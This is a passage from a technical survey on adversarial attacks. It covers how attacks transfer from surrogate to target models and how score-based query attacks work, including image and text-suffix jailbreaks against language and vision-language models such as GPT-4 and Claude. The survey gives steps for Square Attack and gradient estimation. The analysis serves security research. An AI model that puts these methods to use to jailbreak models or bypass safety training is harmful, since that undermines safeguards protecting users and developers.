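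Attackers also usually take many steps, and the gradients change along the way. Jiang and Chen studied attacks in which the image is randomly resized at each step, which makes some attacks succeed and others fail. They compared eight pairs of surrogate and target models. The effect of resizing on gradient alignment at the original image didn't predict which outcomes would change in any of the pairs. Its effect on the average alignment over all ten steps predicted them in all eight, but only weakly (median correlation 0.22). Alignment at the original image can therefore be a useful guide to which models make good surrogates but still fail to predict what will happen to a particular image.

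### Two networks with the same function

Another explanation is that transfer depends on where in the network the attacker makes the change. Researchers had transferred altered images between classifiers and text jailbreaks between language models, but two studies failed to transfer image jailbreaks between vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. To explain the difference, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on the input can transfer because all models receive the same input, while attacks on a model's internal representation, the list of numbers into which it converts the input, generally don't because each model has its own.

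Their proof uses a network that turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ with $H$ numbers and then computes its output as a weighted sum:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

A second network has the representation $\tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $\tilde{w} = Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix. The two matrices cancel in the output:

$$\tilde{w}\cdot\tilde{\phi}(x) = w^{\top}Q\,Q^{-1}\phi(x) = f(x)$$

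The two networks give the same output for every input, including altered ones, so an attack that alters the input has the same effect on both.

Suppose the attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the representation. The first network's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$, and the second's changes by $\tilde{w}\cdot\delta = w\cdot(Q\delta)$. The two changes are equal for every $\delta$ only if $w^{\top}Q = w^{\top}$, which an arbitrary $Q$ won't satisfy.

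If $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection, one can say how much of the damage survives. The best attack on the first network points along $w$. The ratio of the damage on the second network to the damage on the first is then

$$R = \frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. This is the same cosine as in Demontis and colleagues' estimate, with gradients taken with respect to the representation instead of the input. Its average is zero and its variance is $1/H$. There is a 50% chance that the change pushes the second network's output in the direction that the attacker wants. The chance of a strong effect falls exponentially as $H$ grows:

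$$\Pr(|R| \ge t) \le 2\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(H-1)t^2\right)$$

Three of the language models in the study have representations of 4,096 numbers. At that size, a typical $R$ is about 0.016 in magnitude, and the chance that it reaches 0.1 or -0.1 is less than 3 in a billion.

The proof is correct but idealised, because real surrogates and targets don't compute the same function. The researchers also acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation. The result shows that a shared function is enough for input attacks to transfer, but it doesn't show how well they transfer when the functions are only similar.

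### Experiments on three kinds of model

Gupta and colleagues trained ten CIFAR-10 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, then looked for a single change that would push 20 images from one class into another chosen class. Changes to the images worked almost as well on networks they hadn't attacked, but changes to an internal layer worked on the attacked networks and hardly ever on the others. The earliest layer they tried was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks' representations have not yet diverged much there.

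The input attacks were allowed large changes, however, from 0.25 to 1.0 per value. If the inputs run from 0 to 1, even 0.25 is about eight times the usual limit of 8/255. With much smaller changes, Katzir and Elovici fooled only 36% of CIFAR-10 networks that differed from the surrogate in the same way.

For language models, the researchers used *soft prompts*, which are lists of numbers that the attacker inserts directly into the model in place of words. This makes them attacks on the representation. The researchers optimised soft prompts on each of eight models and inserted them into others whose representations had the same length. The prompts almost never worked on a second model, but they were also unreliable on the model they were optimised on, which makes the failures harder to interpret.

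A more convincing test used 13 versions of one Llama 3 model, fine-tuned on three datasets and saved at intervals. Soft prompts transferred consistently between these versions, often working as well as on the original. The average cosine similarity between two versions' representations of the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

A second measure of similarity, CKA, was also high for some of the independent models, reaching 0.99. CKA compares two models by how each one's representations of different texts relate to one another, and it doesn't change if all of one model's representations are rotated together. Two models can therefore have a CKA close to 1 and still be as unaligned as the networks in the proof, because CKA doesn't test whether the representations are similar number by number, as soft prompts require.

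The researchers used 16 vision-language models, each combining an image encoder, a language model and a projector that converts the encoder's output into the language model's format. They optimised a text jailbreak on two of the models, the surrogates, and tried it on the other 14. A single attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% across targets. It tended to be higher when the target had the same language model as the surrogates, while the image encoder made little difference. Attacks on the input can therefore transfer, but an attacker can't be sure how well one will work on a given target.

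Results from the same models help explain why image jailbreaks had failed to transfer. No two models represented the same images similarly after the projector. When the researchers skipped the projector and optimised the image's representation against the language model alone, the attack transferred.

One objection to Gupta and colleagues' account of images is that all of these models take pictures as input, so changing a picture's pixels is an attack on the input by the paper's own definition. They reply that text is the real input of such models and that images act more like changes to their internal state. This fits models built around a projector, but the same argument could be used to relabel any attack that fails to transfer as an attack on internal state. The measurements after the projector are better evidence because they don't depend on how the attack is labeled. The researchers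 also list earlier image attacks that did transfer between vision-language models, though these usually had easier goals than making a single image override the model's instructions for every request.

### What the surrogate has to share with the target

For an attack on the input to transfer, the surrogate must respond to changes near that input much as the target does, so that a direction that raises the surrogate's loss also raises the target's. It doesn't need the same weights or internal representation. An attack on the representation requires much greater similarity, and in these experiments only models closely related to the target had it.

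Attackers can't observe these reactions without the target, so they look for signs of them, such as a shared design, training data or pretrained model. These signs are only partly reliable. Liu and colleagues found that attacks made on one ResNet, a common type of image classifier, didn't necessarily work better on another ResNet than attacks made on a different design. They also fooled the commercial classifier Clarifai without knowing its design or training data, even though its labels were quite different from those of their surrogates. Mamede and colleagues connect the effect of shared pretraining on their deepfake detectors to earlier evidence that fine-tuned models inherit fragile features from the pretrained model. They also warn that a low success rate may only mean the surrogate was a poor match for the target.

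Demontis and colleagues note that an attacker can't measure gradient alignment in the black-box setting they study, where the attacker sends no queries. If the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's is negative, following the surrogate's gradient makes the target more confident in the correct label, and as Cheng and colleagues point out, a pure transfer attack can't correct this. An attacker with access to the target's loss could detect the problem from two values, one at the original input and one a short step along the surrogate's gradient. If the loss falls, the attacker can reverse the direction.

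## When transfer alone is enough and when it fails

Transfer comes closest to working reliably when the attacker has many different surrogates and only wants to change what a model recognises in a picture. It does much worse when the attacker wants to control a model's whole reply, or when the target's training differs in important ways from the surrogates'.

### Adding more surrogates

In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024; not the team that tested five ImageNet classifiers in 2016) measured how much extra surrogates help. They used 64 public ImageNet classifiers of many designs as surrogates and seven others as targets. Their targeted attacks had a budget of 8/255 and had to produce a chosen label (cat, car, ship, deer or bird) for each of 100 photographs.

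Each time the researchers doubled the number of surrogates, the success rate rose by about the same amount. They express this as

$$\text{ASR} = \alpha \log T + C$$

where ASR is the attack success rate, $T$ is the number of surrogates, $C$ is the success rate with one surrogate and $\alpha$ is the speed of the increase. With few surrogates, the results varied a lot depending on which models the researchers picked, so the formula describes an average.

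Suppose that one surrogate gives a success rate of 10% and each doubling adds 8 percentage points.

| Surrogates | Doublings | Success rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 8 | 3 | 34% |
| 64 | 6 | 58% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 90% |
| 4,096 | 12 | 106% |

Further gains require many more models, since going from 32 to 64 surrogates adds no more than going from one to two. The last row is impossible, so the growth must slow down at some point, possibly well below 100% if some targets resist every change within the budget. Liu and colleagues had to cut the budget to 2/255 to see the trend in untargeted attacks, which otherwise reached 100% too easily.

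The attacker also needs a good way to combine the surrogates. A standard method averages the surrogates' gradients, but these increasingly cancelled out as the researchers added surrogates, and the attack stalled. The formula fitted only methods designed to find changes on which the surrogates agree.

### What the theorem does and doesn't support

Liu and colleagues motivate their experiments with a theorem. Let $\hat{x}$ be the altered image with the lowest average loss on the $T$ surrogates, and let $x^*$ be the one with the lowest expected loss over the whole population of models from which the surrogates come. If $\mathbb{L}$ is that expected loss, the gap

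$$\mathbb{L}(\hat{x}) - \mathbb{L}(x^*)$$

shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ as the number of surrogates grows. Each doubling therefore halves what is left of the gap. This would make progress level off, whereas the formula has success rising by the same amount at every doubling, so the theorem doesn't imply the formula. The researchers themselves treat it only as a sign that the attack converges.

The theorem assumes that the surrogates are independent draws from one population. The researchers acknowledge that their surrogates don't strictly meet this condition, since all are public models trained on ImageNet. The theorem is useful against a particular target only if that target also belongs to the population. A private model with different training data, or with training designed to resist attacks, may not belong to it.

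The proof also sets the gradient of the loss to zero at the best image. This is correct for a minimum inside the permitted region, but with a perturbation budget the best image often lies at the edge, where the loss would keep falling if the attacker could go further. In addition, the theorem gives an expected gap of $D/2T$ for the cross-entropy loss, where $D$ is the number of values in the image and $T$ is the number of surrogates. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and 64 surrogates, the gap is about 1,176, while the losses in the experiments usually lay between 0 and 10, so the approximation evidently needs far more than 64 surrogates.

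Even with unlimited surrogates, the attacker would only find $x^*$, the image that works best on average across the population of models. If 90% of those models share a weakness, an image that exploits it fails on a target among the other 10%, even if a different image would have fooled that target.

### Changing what GPT-4o sees

Liu and colleagues also attacked commercial models that accept pictures, this time using 12 CLIP encoders as surrogates. CLIP models are trained to match pictures with their captions, and their encoders turn a picture into a list of numbers that reflects its content. They altered each photograph until the encoders represented it much as they would a picture of an object the researchers had chosen. They then asked the target model to describe the photograph and counted a success if the description mentioned that object.

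| Chosen object | GPT-4o, 8/255 | GPT-4o, 16/255 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 8/255 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 58% | 99% | 56% | 91% |
| Bird | 56% | 97% | 38% | 80% |
| Ship | 57% | 91% | 41% | 79% |
| Deer | 40% | 89% | 37% | 74% |
| Car | 22% | 52% | 18% | 42% |

The researchers' headline success rate of more than 90% on GPT-4o holds for three of the five objects, and only with the larger budget. Under their stricter measure, which doesn't count an attack as successful if the description mentions noise or poor image quality, most success rates at 8/255 were still above 30%.

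An attack that succeeds 99% of the time without any queries is reliable by almost any standard, at least against these models from 2024. But success becomes harder to interpret as the perturbation budget grows. Liu and colleagues say that at 16/255 or more the original photograph loses its influence and the attack "degenerates to an image generation task". At 64/255, their pictures visibly contain fur, antlers and feathers, so a model that mentions a cat in one of them may be partly right.

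### Controlling the whole reply

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) set the harder goal of finding a single image that would make a model give harmful and useful answers to many different harmful requests. They used more than 40 open vision-language models, including 18 they had built themselves.

When the attacker had access to a model's weights, the attack always worked, usually within 500 steps. But images made using one model had little or no effect on any other. The researchers then made images using three groups of eight models. Each image worked on all eight models in its group, even with new requests, but on none outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one, so a weakness shared by the group was easy to find.

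The researchers next tried targets that were almost copies of the surrogate, using Claude 3 Opus to score the replies for harmfulness. Images scored about 87.5% on the model they were made on. On versions with the same starting weights and some additional training data, the score rose from about 15% without an attack to between 40% and 60% with one. Further training also weakened the attack. An image made after one pass through the training data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with about 30% without an attack.

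Eight closely related surrogates were enough for a strong attack. The researchers took nine near-copies, held back one at a time as the target, and made the image on the other eight. The harmfulness score came close to its maximum on every target except one, which had gone through a different sequence of training stages and was unaffected by the attack.

The number of surrogates therefore mattered much less than how closely they were related to the target. Using eight surrogates related to the target usually led to nearly full success, whereas using eight unrelated ones didn't help the attacker. The researchers couldn't say exactly how similar the models must be, because they had no mathematical definition of "highly similar". They also don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible, only that they largely failed to find them despite serious efforts.

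These failures are compatible with the GPT-4o result because the two attacks have to change the target in different ways. To make a model mention a cat, the attacker only has to change what the image encoder detects. Models trained on similar pictures and captions have all learned to detect cats, and the rest of the target describes what the encoder passes on, as it normally would. An image that makes a model answer every harmful request has to override the language model's training. Gupta and colleagues attribute the failure of such attacks to differences in how each model represents images internally.

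The goal may be only part of the explanation, though. The two teams used different surrogates, targets and measures of success. Liu and colleagues also altered each photograph separately, while Schaeffer and colleagues needed one image to work for all requests. A direct test would pursue both goals with the same surrogates and targets.

### Text suffixes

A text jailbreak also has to override a language model's training, yet the first results on transfer were much more favourable to the attacker. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the gradients of small open models to search for suffixes, which are short, mostly meaningless strings of text that make a model more likely to comply with a harmful request. They tested the suffixes on 388 new requests to commercial models. The text reports success rates of 87.9%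 on GPT-3.5 and 53.6% on GPT-4, though the results table gives slightly lower figures.

| What the attacker adds to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| The best single suffix | 47.4% | 34.5% | 1.8% |
| Three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 1.3% |
| Each of these four options in turn, until one works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 2.1% |

The last row isn't a pure transfer result, because the attacker has to read the target's replies to know when to stop. Even the second row depends on some feedback, since the researchers identified the best suffix from its results on the target. Joining the suffixes made the attack much more successful on GPT-3.5 but less successful on GPT-4, which often failed to understand the longer text and asked for clarification. An attacker with no access to the target wouldn't know whether to send one suffix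 or the joined version.

Zou and colleagues also found that success on commercial models rose during the first half of an optimisation run and then began to fall, although the loss on the surrogates didn't get worse. As in the image experiments in *SoK*, the attacker would have needed the target's answers to find the best stopping point.

A year later, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search with the same groups of surrogates and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. The average gain in success rate from adding a suffix was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama 2 7B and Starling-7B-beta, even though the test used the same requests as the search, which should have made success easier.

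All three models had been trained with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers were generally more vulnerable, though one of them, OpenChat-3.5, also resisted the transferred suffixes. Meade and colleagues reproduced the earlier success on GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They warn that companies may have since patched their commercial models against known suffixes. They also judged replies mainly with another model instead of searching for particular phrases, so their success rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

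Some of these failures had little to do with transfer. Suffixes made directly on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 raised the attack success rate by only 4 percentage points on average, so even a white-box attacker would have done badly with this method.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for properties that predict when a suffix will work on new requests. They made 10,000 suffixes on each of four open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. For each model, they calculated a *refusal direction*, which is the difference between its average internal activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Suffixes that pushed the activations further away from refusal were more likely to work on other requests. In three of the four models, this was the strongest predictor. Whether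 two requests had similar meanings mattered little to whether a suffix made for one worked on the other.

The researchers also tested suffixes across models, and those made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5, which had weaker safety training, than Qwen suffixes did on Llama. The measured properties explained about 35% of the variation in success from Llama to Qwen. Qwen suffixes almost never worked on Llama, and the researchers found no significant predictors of success in that direction. These measurements help explain transfer after the fact, but an outside attacker can't make them because they require the target's internal activations.

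### How large perturbations inflate transfer scores

Attacks on image classifiers can appear to transfer often or rarely, depending on the test. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* shows this with seven attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested on three ordinary classifiers with other designs. All the models had classified the 500 test images correctly before the attack. The table gives average success rates for projected gradient descent and for OPS, the best of the attacks designed to transfer.

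| Goal and budget | Projected gradient descent | OPS |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, 16/255 | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Any wrong label, 4/255 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| A chosen wrong label, 16/255 | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| A chosen wrong label, 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Researchers commonly report the first kind of test. The paper warns that a perturbation of 16/255 can damage an image so much that many models get it wrong, even if they share no weakness. The drop at 4/255 doesn't prove this, because a smaller perturbation also weakens an attack on a real shared weakness. The targeted result at 16/255 is better evidence, because OPS produced the chosen label every time on its own surrogate, so the attack was working, but few of the altered images produced that label on other models.

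These low targeted rates apply to attackers with a single surrogate, since the paper left out attacks that use several. Liu and colleagues used many surrogates and a perturbation budget of only 8/255. Their strongest method made the target classifiers assign a chosen label to 58% to 79% of pictures, in tests with two labels and three classifiers. A large and varied set of surrogates can therefore reach higher targeted rates than a single surrogate, even with a smaller perturbation.

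### Targets and surrogates trained to resist attack

In adversarial training, developers train a model on altered inputs so that it learns to resist them. *Defense That Attacks* tested how this affects transfer, using surrogates and targets with and without such training. Its attacks were untargeted, with a budget of 16/255. The table shows the targets' accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean stronger transfer.

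| Surrogates | Attack-resistant targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-resistant | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

*Defense That Attacks* concludes that adversarial training creates weaknesses that resistant models share. The pattern in the table supports this, but the low accuracy in the first cell exaggerates the danger. The resistant models classified only 50% to 72% of ordinary pictures correctly, and they had trained against changes of 2/255, an eighth of the budget in the test. Even a white-box attack with a budget of 5/255 cut their accuracy to between 3% and 13%.

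At 4/255, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found much lower rates. Attacks made with projected gradient descent on one resistant classifier fooled another on 1.4% to 13.6% of images. White-box attacks on the same targets succeeded on 14.2% to 42.0%, so transfer attacks worked about a tenth to a third as often. Resistant classifiers seem to share some weaknesses, but a transfer attacker who relies on them will usually fail.

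The gap between transferred and white-box attacks was smaller for models that answer questions about pictures. The paper compared systems that differed only in their image encoders. When both encoders were adversarially trained, transferred attacks succeeded 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, compared with about 13% for white-box attacks. Attacks made on an ordinary CLIP encoder almost never worked on the adversarially trained ones.

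Transfer was far stronger against *purifiers*, which try to remove an attacker's changes before an image reaches the classifier. The paper tested eight of them with a budget of 4/255. Attacks designed without a purifier caused errors on 5% to 33% of images. When the attacker included a different purifier in the surrogate, the error rate rose to between 58% and 96%. The purifiers themselves caused some of these errors, as they led to errors on 2% to 13% of images without any attack.

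The attacker in this test knew two important things: the exact classifier behind the purifier and the general type of defence. The researchers used the same classifier in the surrogate and the target. Most of the eight purifiers used diffusion models, which remove noise in steps, and so did the surrogate purifier. When the researchers replaced the surrogate purifier with a simple blurring filter, success against one diffusion purifier, DiffPure, fell from 63.6% to 7.4%.

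### Ballots that defeated queries but not transfer

Access to a target doesn't always give an attacker an advantage over transfer. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) attacked eight classifiers that decide whether a bubble on a ballot is filled or blank. In their scenario, someone who controls the printing of ballots adds faint marks so that a blank bubble counts as filled. The researchers altered the bubble images on a computer, printed and scanned them, and removed noise with another network before classification.

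One of the classifiers, ProtoPNet-VGG16, read every printed bubble correctly under all five query attacks in the main test. But when the researchers used one of those attacks, ADBA, to make bubbles against other classifiers, ProtoPNet-VGG16 misread between 4.6% and 21.6% of them, depending on which classifier they had targeted. ADBA, a decision-based attack, could use up to 10,000 queries, but none of the queries used to make these transferred bubbles went to ProtoPNet-VGG16.

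The direct attack, ADBA, had worked well before printing, reducing ProtoPNet-VGG16's accuracy on digital images to 50%. The attacker had learned from queries how the classifier treated digital images, but the attack also had to survive a printer and a scanner. Query attacks of this kind often stop close to the target's decision boundary, where a little noise can undo them. Bubbles made for another classifier may lie further past this one's boundary, although the study didn't test that explanation.

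Another classifier, ResNet20, also withstood all five query attacks in print. It is a weaker counterexample because it misclassified at most 1.0% of the ADBA bubbles made for other classifiers. Its accuracy fell to 60.4% under an attack made on a surrogate, but this was a hybrid attack because the attacker had trained the surrogate with 32,000 queries to ResNet20.

The shape of the perturbation also mattered in that attack, which limited the total change to the image and so allowed a few strong marks. With the same kind of surrogate but a limit of 16/255 on each pixel, ResNet20 made no errors. Faint changes spread over the whole bubble may not survive printing.

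One classifier in the study, SNN VGG16, misread exactly half of the transferred bubbles, whichever model they came from. Half of the test bubbles were blank and half were filled, so the classifier probably gave them all the same label, in which case the result is not evidence about transfer.

The ProtoPNet-VGG16 result is an exception to the idea that queries to the target help more than transfer. Even so, the most effective set of bubbles failed 78% of the time, so the result doesn't show that transfer is reliable. In a fairer test of the value of queries, the attacker would print and scan each candidate before showing it to the classifier, and so learn about the complete system.

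### Which facts about the target predicted success

Knowing the target's design helped less than one might expect. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested how well seven attacks transferred between two versions of ResNet-50, one adversarially trained and one not. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, attacks made on the ordinary version fooled the adversarially trained one on at most 2.2% of images, and attacks in the other direction succeeded at most 6.4% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that image jailbreaks transferred no better when the surrogate and the target had the same image encoder or the same language model. Meade and colleagues couldn't reliably transfer adversarial suffixes between two sizes of Llama 2.

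The target's training was a better predictor of whether an attack would transfer. Success depended on whether the target had been through adversarial training or preference optimisation, which type of purifier protected it, and whether it had started from the same weights as the surrogates. An attacker can sometimes find these facts in a developer's documentation. For the ballots, success also depended on what happened to the input before it reached the classifier.

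But small differences in training can also matter. The one near-copy that resisted Schaeffer and colleagues' attack had the same starting weights as the others. Its developers first trained only the part that connects the image encoder to the language model, then trained that part and the language model together. The other models were trained without the first stage. According to earlier work that Schaeffer and colleagues cite, the two procedures produce equally capable models, so a developer might see no reason to mention which one it used.

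## Attacks that use the model's confidence scores

An attacker who can read the target's confidence scores can make a small change to the input and see whether the score of the correct label rises or falls. Some score-based attacks use many such comparisons to estimate the gradient that a white-box attacker would compute. Others keep the changes that lower the correct label's score, without estimating a gradient.

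### Measuring the gradient one value at a time

To find how the loss $L$ depends on the $i$-th colour value of an image, the attacker can send the image twice, once with that value raised by a small amount $h$ and once with it lowered by $h$. The slope is approximately

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

where $e_i$ is a change of 1 in the $i$-th value and 0 in all the others. If $h$ is 0.0001 and the two losses are 0.5502 and 0.5498, the slope is 0.0004 divided by 0.0002, or 2. The attacker doesn't need the weights to work out the loss, because cross-entropy depends only on the score of the correct label.

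This method, called finite differences, needs a very large number of queries for images. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, and each value takes two queries, so a single gradient takes 301,056. Projected gradient descent needs a new gradient at every step, so 100 steps would take about 30 million queries.

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) made finite differences practical by never measuring the whole gradient. The attack measures the slopes of 128 random values at a time and updates those values before picking more. For large images, it starts with a pattern of 32 by 32 pixels enlarged to cover the picture, which leaves only 3,072 values to adjust. If progress stalls, it switches to a finer pattern and concentrates on the regions that have changed most. Chen and colleagues report that the attack was about as effective as a leading white-box attack but took longer to run.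 They argue that rough slopes are good enough, since the fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each slope.

### Measuring all the values at once

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed every value in the image at the same time. Their attack draws $n$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_n$, each a list of normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. It tries a small step of size $\sigma$ forwards and backwards along each direction, then averages the directions, weighting each by the change in loss:

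$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[L(x+\sigma u_i) - L(x-\sigma u_i)\right]u_i$$

A direction that raises the loss gets a positive weight, one that lowers it gets a negative weight, and one that doesn't change it gets zero weight. The researchers used the probability of the label they wanted instead of $L$, but the calculation is the same.

A short derivation shows how good the estimate is. For small $\sigma$, the loss is nearly linear, so the difference in brackets is about $2\sigma(u_i \cdot g)$, where $g$ is the true gradient. The estimate is then

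$$\hat{g} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i\cdot g)\,u_i$$

The dot product of the estimate $\hat{g}$ and the true gradient $g$ is the average of the squares $(u_i\cdot g)^2$, which is about $\|g\|^2$. Squares can't be negative, so the estimate can't point against the true gradient, unlike a surrogate's gradient, which sometimes does.

The estimate is much longer than the true gradient, however, because it contains a lot of irrelevant movement. In $d$ dimensions, each $u_i$ has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, and different random directions are almost perpendicular. The average of $n$ such terms therefore has a length of about $\|g\|\sqrt{d/n}$. When $n$ is much smaller than $d$, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is

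$$\cos\varphi \approx \frac{\|g\|^2}{\|g\|\cdot\|g\|\sqrt{d/n}} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}$$

The table applies this to a 224-by-224 image.

| Pairs of queries | Total queries | Expected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0026 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.018 |
| 1,505 | 3,010 | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.18 |

An attacker needs about 3,000 queries to estimate the target's gradient as accurately as a surrogate whose gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the target's. Doubling the cosine similarity takes four times as many queries.

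### Why weak steps add up

With a cosine of 0.018, almost all of each step is wasted movement. But the useful parts of successive steps all point the same way, while the wasted parts point in new random directions and mostly cancel. Over $K$ steps, the useful movement grows in proportion to $K$ and the wasted movement only in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$. If the gradient stays the same, 100 steps of 50 pairs each give a total change with a cosine of about 0.18, the same as a single step using 5,000 pairs. A transfer attacker who follows the same surrogate gradient 100 times repeats the same error, so the cosine does not improve.

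The attack can also succeed with a cosine well below 1. If the loss is linear and the budget allows a change $R$ times as long as a white-box attacker needs, the attack succeeds once the cosine reaches $1/R$, which takes about $d/R^2$ pairs of queries. In the earlier example, a budget of 8/255 allows a change about 12 times as long as a white-box attacker needs, so the score-based attacker needs roughly 1,050 pairs, or 2,100 queries.

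Ilyas and colleagues tested their attack on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. They used 25 or 50 pairs of queries per step (the paper's text and pseudocode give different numbers), so the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients was only about 0.01. With changes to each pixel value limited to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack still made the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label for 99.2% of 1,000 images. The median number of queries was 11,550, about 2% of what finite differences would need to estimate one full gradient.

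Restricting the search to coarse patterns, as in *ZOO*, can make each query more informative. If the search covers 3,072 values instead of 150,528, an estimate from 50 pairs of queries has a cosine of about 0.13 with the part of the gradient that coarse patterns can represent. The restriction helps if this part accounts for more than about 2% of the gradient's squared length, which is plausible for images because neighbouring pixels often have similar gradients.

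A score-based attack's weak updates add up only if nothing reverses them. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) includes a toy example in which an image-generation process pulls the input back toward its original class after each update. With 8 queries per update, a score-based attack fooled the target in 10% of 100 runs, compared with 29% for a transfer attack.

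### Searching without a gradient

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use random search, which proposes a change, tests it and keeps it if it helps. For an untargeted attack with a limit on each colour value, the procedure is:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each of the three colour channels (red, green and blue) up or down by the full budget $\epsilon$, at random.
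2. Pick a square at a random position. In each colour channel, set every value in the square to $\epsilon$ above its original value, or set every value to $\epsilon$ below it.
3. Send the image to the target and calculate the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label.
4. Keep the square if the margin fell, and otherwise restore the previous image. Stop when the margin is negative, because the target's label is then wrong.

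The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule. With the settings used for ImageNet, the first squares in a 224-by-224 image are 50 pixels wide. They shrink to 35 pixels after 10 proposals, 25 after 50 and 18 after 200, and are 3 pixels wide by the end of a 10,000-query search.

In a hypothetical run, the target model assigns a probability of 0.80 to the correct label and 0.05 to the next most likely label before the attack, so the margin is 0.75.

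| Query | Image sent to the target | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stripes only | 0.60 | Starting point |
| 2 | A square in the top left corner | 0.66 | Discard |
| 3 | A square over the animal's head | 0.41 | Keep |
| 4 | A square in the background | 0.44 | Discard |
| 5 | A square overlapping the one on the head | 0.12 | Keep |
| 6 | A square over the animal's body | -0.08 | Keep and stop |

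At each query, the attacker only needs to know whether the new margin is lower than the best so far. This search makes one large change and observes its actual effect, whereas a gradient predicts the effect of very small changes in every direction. The search can therefore work even if the loss near the original image is flat or so jagged that the gradient is misleading.

The squares work well because many image classifiers apply small square filters across the image, and a square contains more complete filter positions than any other shape with the same number of pixels. Using one sign throughout the square also helps when the gradient is similar across neighbouring pixels. If the gradient is the same everywhere in a square $h$ pixels wide, shifting every pixel in the same direction has an effect proportional to $h^2$, whereas with a random sign for each pixel, most of the effects cancel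 and the typical total is proportional to $h$. For a square 50 pixels wide, the uniform shift is about 50 times as effective.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices on an ordinary ResNet-50. All versions of the attack eventually succeeded on every image. The attack took 401 queries on average when it changed scattered pixels with independent signs, 153 when it changed squares with independent signs, and 73 when it changed squares with one sign per colour channel. Replacing the initial stripes with random noise raised the average from 73 to 91 and the median from 11 to 26.

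The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results. For a smooth loss, a related search provably approaches a point where the gradient is almost zero, but the target may still classify that image correctly. The proof assumes that there is no perturbation budget and that the signs within each square are independent. It doesn't cover squares with a single sign because they can miss some gradients entirely. If the gradient alternates like a checkerboard, a two-by-two square covers two positive and two negative values, and their effects cancel.

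### Success and query counts on ordinary classifiers

The table gives results for Square Attack on ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The perturbation budget assumes pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, so 0.05 is about 13/255. The query counts cover successful attacks only.

| Target | Goal | Budget | Success | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Any wrong label | 0.05 | 100% | 31 | 1 |
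| ResNet-50 | Any wrong label | 0.05 | 100% | 73 | 11 |
| Inception v3 | Any wrong label | 0.05 | 99.7% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | Any wrong label | 4/255 | 99.7% | 652 | 213 |
| Inception v3 | Any wrong label | 4/255 | 94.6% | 1,013 | 391 |
| Inception v3 | A chosen wrong label | 0.05 | 100% | 4,584 | 2,859 |

The median of 1 on VGG-16 means that the stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the images. At 4/255, the best transfer attack from a single surrogate in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* had an average success rate of 14.3%. The targets were different, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

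Square Attack is less dominant when the limit is on the total length of the change. In targeted attacks on Inception v3 under such a limit, it failed on 33.5% of images within 60,000 queries, compared with 24.5% for Bandits, a gradient-estimation attack that reuses information from earlier steps. This fits a general pattern that Suya and colleagues describe in *SoK*. Gradient estimation tends to do better when the attacker wants the smallest possible change, and gradient-free search when the change only has to stay within a fixed limit, especially one that applies to each value separately.

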